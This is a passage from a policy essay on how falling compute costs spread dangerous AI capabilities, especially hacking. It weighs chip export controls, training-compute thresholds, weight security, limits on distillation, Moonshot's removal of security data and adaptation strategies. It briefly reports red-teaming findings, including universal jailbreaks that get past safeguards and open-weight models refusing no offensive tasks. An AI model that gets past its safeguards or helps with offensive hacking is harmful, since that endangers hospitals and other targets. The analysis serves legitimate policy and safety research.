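Koomey analyzed the later data separately in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that even this very regular trend had slowed after 2000, with the doubling time lengthening to 2.6 years. Until about then, shrinking a transistor had also reduced its power use in proportion. A twentyfold efficiency gain takes 6.9 years at the old rate and 11.2 at the new one, so a forecast made in 2000 that assumed the old rate could have predicted that gain about four years too early.

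Yet smartphones spread around the world during the slowdown. Koomey's explanation suggests that one reason is that efficiency in typical use improved faster than his trend figures, which describe machines working at full load. Most devices spend nearly all their time idle or asleep. AI forecasters also risk measuring the wrong thing if they track energy per token when users care about energy per finished task.

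### Strong encryption

Encryption is a closer precedent, because it is software that governments tried to control. In 1978, the RSA method made it possible to send secret messages to someone you had never met, but encrypting or decrypting with it could take a million multiplications or more, as Kochanski recalls in *Some aspects of public-key encryption*. Kochanski's company announced a chip to do this arithmetic in 1985, when any personal computer using such encryption would have needed special hardware. Processors then became 1,000 times faster over about twenty years, and ordinary users no longer needed the chip.

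Strong encryption did reach ordinary people once their machines could run it, well before that thousandfold gain. Zimmermann (2021) recounts in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that his free encryption program, PGP, went onto the internet in June 1991. According to Flamm (1997), in *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate*, the price of computing power fell 20 to 30% a year, which is only a four- to ninefold improvement between 1985 and 1991. A forecast that required computing to become 1,000 times cheaper than in 1985 would have given 2004 at the earliest. PGP was practical after a much smaller improvement, partly because it used the slow method only to protect a short key and encrypted the message itself with a faster one. This design brought the date forward by more than a decade, much as smaller models have done in AI.

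Cheap computing also didn't determine when encryption became common. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Diffie and Landau judge that American export controls prevented its widespread use for forty of the fifty years they were in place. They attribute the government's retreat in 2000 mainly to demand created by the internet's growth, open-source software that no single company controlled, and pressure from an industry that made more than half its sales abroad. By then, the encryption program PGP had been available for almost nine years. The cost of computing could indicate roughly when strong encryption became possible on a home computer, but not when companies would build it into their products.

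The requirement can also change. Flamm notes that cheaper computers also helped codebreakers, so users needed longer keys to stay protected. Similarly, an AI attacker may need more ability as defenders fix the flaws that today's models can find. In the formula, C would then grow while g reduced it, and the date would depend on both.

In one respect, the comparison with encryption overstates how much efficiency matters to the spread of AI. Encryption programs were small, and a programmer could write one from a published description. A frontier model's abilities are in its weights, which nobody can reconstruct from a paper without data, chips and a great deal of money. Cheaper computing was therefore closer to being enough for encryption to spread than it is for AI, which usually also needs someone to train a comparable model and decide to release it.

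## What this means for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous abilities from reaching more actors. Efficiency is a poor predictor of when an ability will spread, but efficiency gains steadily reduce the chips, electricity and money an actor needs, and most controls work by restricting those inputs. How much these gains weaken a control depends on what it targets.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A rule for the world's ten largest training runs has a frontier target, and it still covers only ten runs as training gets cheaper. A rule meant to prevent anyone from having a model that could help a novice hack a power grid has a fixed-capability target, and it has to cover more people each year because the cost of that capability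 keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

### Chip export controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, and inspectors would check that chips were still where their owners had declared them. Firmware could also make a chip stop working in a country where it is not allowed. The chip can estimate its position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres from the delay of signals to several landmarks.

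Such controls can only delay a developer. If they limit it to a tenth of the leader's computation, the delay is 10 to 15 months, by the same calculation as for Zhipu AI with yearly falls of 16- and 6-fold. A far stricter control that limits the developer to a hundredth only doubles the delay, to 20 to 31 months. The delay applies again to each new ability for as long as the control maintains the ratio.

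Restrictions on access to advanced chips are difficult to maintain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and points out that controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chip, which is under US export controls.

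Chip controls can do little to stop people who only want to run a model. Puri estimated that ten old data-centre chips would be enough for any of several harmful campaigns, and Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement. But these people depend on developers to train and publish models, so controls can still hinder them indirectly. If a control slows Moonshot or Z.ai by several months, criminals must also wait longer to download that developer's next model.

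### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, and the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. The operation count is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test the model.

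A fixed threshold gradually stops covering the ability that lawmakers had in mind. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, another developer can reach the same ability two years later with

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Other published rates give very different results:

| Yearly fall | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
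|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, the training computation needed for the ability falls below even the European threshold after about 15 months. A government could lower its threshold every year to keep pace, but the rule would then cover more and more developers. After three years the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²³ operations, not far above the roughly 3 × 10²³ that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3.

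Efficiency also makes secret training runs harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to reveal undeclared data centres easily. If H100 chips run at 40% of their peak efficiency (an assumed figure), a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, or 23 megawatts for 90 days, counting only the chips. If the operations needed fall sixfold each year and chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, training the same capability two years later would take about 325 kilowatts for 90 days. A 23-megawatt site needs a large grid connection and visible cooling equipment, while an ordinary commercial building could supply 325 kilowatts. Better chips account for only a factor of two in this 71-fold drop, and better algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 36.

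*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that existing governance assumes a "Big Compute" world, which smaller, decentralised models may end. Thresholds can still work if they target frontier models. Bernardi and colleagues think controls based on relative performance may remain feasible for longer than those based on an absolute level of performance. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so that it reflects the state of the art. If the Commission raises the threshold along with the frontier, the law will keep covering a few large developers, but it will stop covering new models that only match an older frontier model.

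### Keeping weights closed and secure

Keeping a model's weights secret stops its abilities from spreading only until another developer matches them and publishes its own weights. AISI estimates this period at four to seven months for hacking. A theft could end it in a day, and even good security can't extend it.

Compressing a model makes it slightly easier to steal. At one gigabit per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 12 hours at 16 bits per parameter and about three hours at four bits. Models can also spread through careless sharing. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

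Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep out the best-resourced intelligence services. They think the attempt would take years and drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. They want security that can stop terrorist organisations and ideological insiders. They think publicly releasing weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could download the weights too.

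As long as the weights stay closed, the provider can also refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past safeguards) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The providers of closed models can fix such weaknesses for every user, but Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

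### Limits on distillation

Providers can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or selling only to approved customers. By the rough calculation given earlier, distillation shortens a follower's lag by four to six months, so stopping distillation entirely might nearly double the current lag in hacking capabilities.

A ban on training models on another model's outputs is hard to enforce because copying takes so few tokens. The 4 billion tokens that taught other models to reason like DeepSeek-R1, split across a thousand accounts, would be only 4 million each. By comparison, AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt on its simulated company network. Copying also gets cheaper as prices fall. At $30 per million output tokens, roughly GPT-5.5's price, 4 billion tokens cost $120,000, and a tenfold price drop would cut that to $12,000.

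Kratsios also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to The Decoder, K3's weak results on hacking tests lend the accusation some support. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 ran its own code on the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a lack of training on security tasks would produce the same pattern. Moonshot's next model improved greatly at hacking after much more reinforcement learning.

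### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

That next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the best public test of whether a developer can publish a strong model without its most dangerous skills. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

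Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
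| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only a sixth of the improvement since K3. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3. At that pace, the removal set Moonshot back by about two weeks, or four if we compare the odds of success instead of percentage points. It kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open-weight model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. An attacker who wants the best open model for this kind of task can use DeepSeek's, so one developer's restraint has little effect unless the others do the same.

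Filtering might work better if developers did it from the start. K3.1 Pro was trained further from K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it began with whatever K3 had learned. Writing exploits also draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot kept on purpose. Dangerous biology may depend more on obscure facts and laboratory methods, which a model can't work out if they were missing from its training data. Li's finding that rare facts take up space in a model, whatever its age, gives some reason to expect filtering to be more effective for biology.

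But anyone with the weights can train the missing knowledge back in or give the model documents to read, and cheaper training makes the first option easier every year. Filtering also has a downside for legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing virology from a model may hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease.

### Which rules cover open-weight models

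The main American framework excludes open-weight models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* ("White House calls AI giants to a closed-door meeting: is the US framework for AI models settled?"; 高, 2026) describes the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government and selected partners up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered, and the order prohibits using the framework as a compulsory licence.

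Officials discussed the White House's finished framework for testing AI models with companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it.

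The government has also used stronger powers on closed models. 高 reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whom officials approved one by one.

| Government | Rule | Date | Does it cover open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
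| United States | Voluntary testing before release | Order of June 2026, framework of August 2026 | No |
| California | SB 53: safety plans and incident reports, above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| European Union | AI Act: risk assessment and security, above 10²⁵ operations | Duties began in August 2025 | Yes, above the threshold |
| China | Draft export controls on AI hacking tools | October 2026 | Unclear |

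China's draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment in late October, according to AsiaOne. Its effect on models like Kimi depends on whether publishing weights that foreigners can download counts as exporting them, and whether a general-purpose model counts as a hacking tool. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, thinks China's existing rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

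The American exemption is odd because testing before release is more useful for open models than for closed ones. If a test finds a problem after release, a company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can withdraw published weights. One defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so officials will often have tested a stronger closed model first. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also argue that open models improve competition and help defenders. Neither argument justifies skipping a voluntary test. UK AISI and CAISI needed only a week after Kimi K3's launch to publish preliminary results, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

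### Control or adaptation

Most participants in this debate agree that AI could help small groups do great harm, but they disagree about how long anyone can keep that ability from those groups and what to do in the meantime.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other but can't count on deterring terrorists, so states must limit what terrorists can do. Their proposal relies on controlling chips because computation is physical and, in the analyses they cite, has a correlation of over 95% with benchmark performance. That correlation is good evidence that more computation gives better models, but the computation needed for a particular ability can still fall. Once a developer has openly released a model with that ability, a terrorist needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it.

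Their political argument is stronger. The United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on dangerous weapons out of self-preservation, and they expect China to have the same interest in AI. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's decisions about what to publish probably matter more than any system for tracking chips. Its draft export controls and Moonshot's data removal suggest that some restraint is possible, though both are modest so far.

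Choussat, who writes about AI and weapons on the forum LessWrong, wants much stronger controls on AI. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even human-level assistance could let non-state actors acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that this capability will spread by default as prices fall. Choussat thinks the failure to control encryption turned out well only because encryption mainly protects people. If cheap AI mainly helps attackers, failing to control it would be a disaster. Export controls and secrecy only delay other developers, so a lasting solution would need powerful states, above all the United States and China, to enforce limits on everyone else.

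The measured lags make such a plan harder to carry out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. If an ability takes only months to reach open-weight models, the great powers would have to agree on controls before it appears, without proof of the danger. Choussat could reply that this is a reason to start now, which is fair if attackers have a lasting advantage. The evidence on hacking doesn't show one yet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Attackers are more likely to have a lasting advantage with engineered diseases, where one success could kill millions and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

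In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this kind of state power requires strong justification. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria, an emergency order banning open weights would be extraordinary in all three ways, while voluntary tests before release would rank low. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest.

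Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and eventually limit even access through providers. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the system, and the harm would be worse if society had relied on it. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover. As a precedent, they point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. These tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems better.

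The measured lags support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months, but that time can be valuable. If open models trail by five months and controls add three, defenders get 60% more time. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience.

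Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. Society can intervene at three points, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents placed among the real ones can reduce the damage. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used, so they keep working when models get cheaper, though they may need strengthening when models get better.

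Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer combines the two approaches. The buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Limited controls are worthwhile if they lengthen the buffer, but the aim is to use that time, not to prevent the spread forever. Toner wrote of open equivalents arriving after "months or years", and the current figures for hacking are at the short end of that range. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks.

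This position best fits the evidence on hacking. Defenders can fix much of their software within months, and no control seems able to hold for years. For biology, stronger controls may be justified because many of the defences take longer to build. Nobody has yet measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in dangerous biology, the way AISI has for hacking, so the length of that lag is largely a guess.

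### Using a buffer of several months

Defenders can gain time by testing models before release. Early access under the American framework could add up to a month to AISI's four to seven months. Tests during training could add more, since OpenAI finished GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The most useful tests are those no model can pass yet, because the first success gives a clear warning. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model still scored 0% on one such test, CyScenarioBench, at the end of 2025.

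A hospital or power company could then plan in stages:

| Stage | What defenders can do | Efficiency data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model shows the ability | Get early access and search their own software for flaws | Cost per flaw found, to decide how much code to check |
| Only closed models have it | Install fixes, isolate machines that can't take them and practise restoring backups | Trend in the cost of a successful attack |
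| An open-weight model has it | Ask hosting companies to watch for misuse and prepare for more attacks | Memory needed, to judge who can run the model privately |
| It runs on one gaming card | Assume that no provider can see or stop an attack | Time and energy per attempt, to estimate how many attacks one person can run |

During the first two stages, defenders can use models that most attackers can't. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs also help the largest investors stay ahead, so defenders who work with them may keep an advantage later. Defenders still have to install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and extending rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. For attacks that succeed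 anyway, Bernardi and colleagues suggest spare infrastructure, rapid repair plans and compensation.

Several months is too short for many biological defences. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could buy equipment within a buffer of this length, but it couldn't count on developing a new vaccine, so it would have to start such projects based on a forecast. Toner thinks the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens has already begun.

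Efficiency data is most useful for predicting which targets will be next. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $500 from attacking a small clinic, and an attack takes $1,000 of computation, about what Epoch AI reported for an exploit against one release of Firefox. The attack loses money today, but it would break even in about three months if the cost of computation fell 13-fold a year, or in about seven and a half months if it fell threefold a year. A health ministry could use that range to decide how soon small clinics need the protection that large hospitals already have. The criminal's other costs, such as finding victims and collecting payment, probably fall more slowly than the price of computation, so the attack may break even later than this range suggests.
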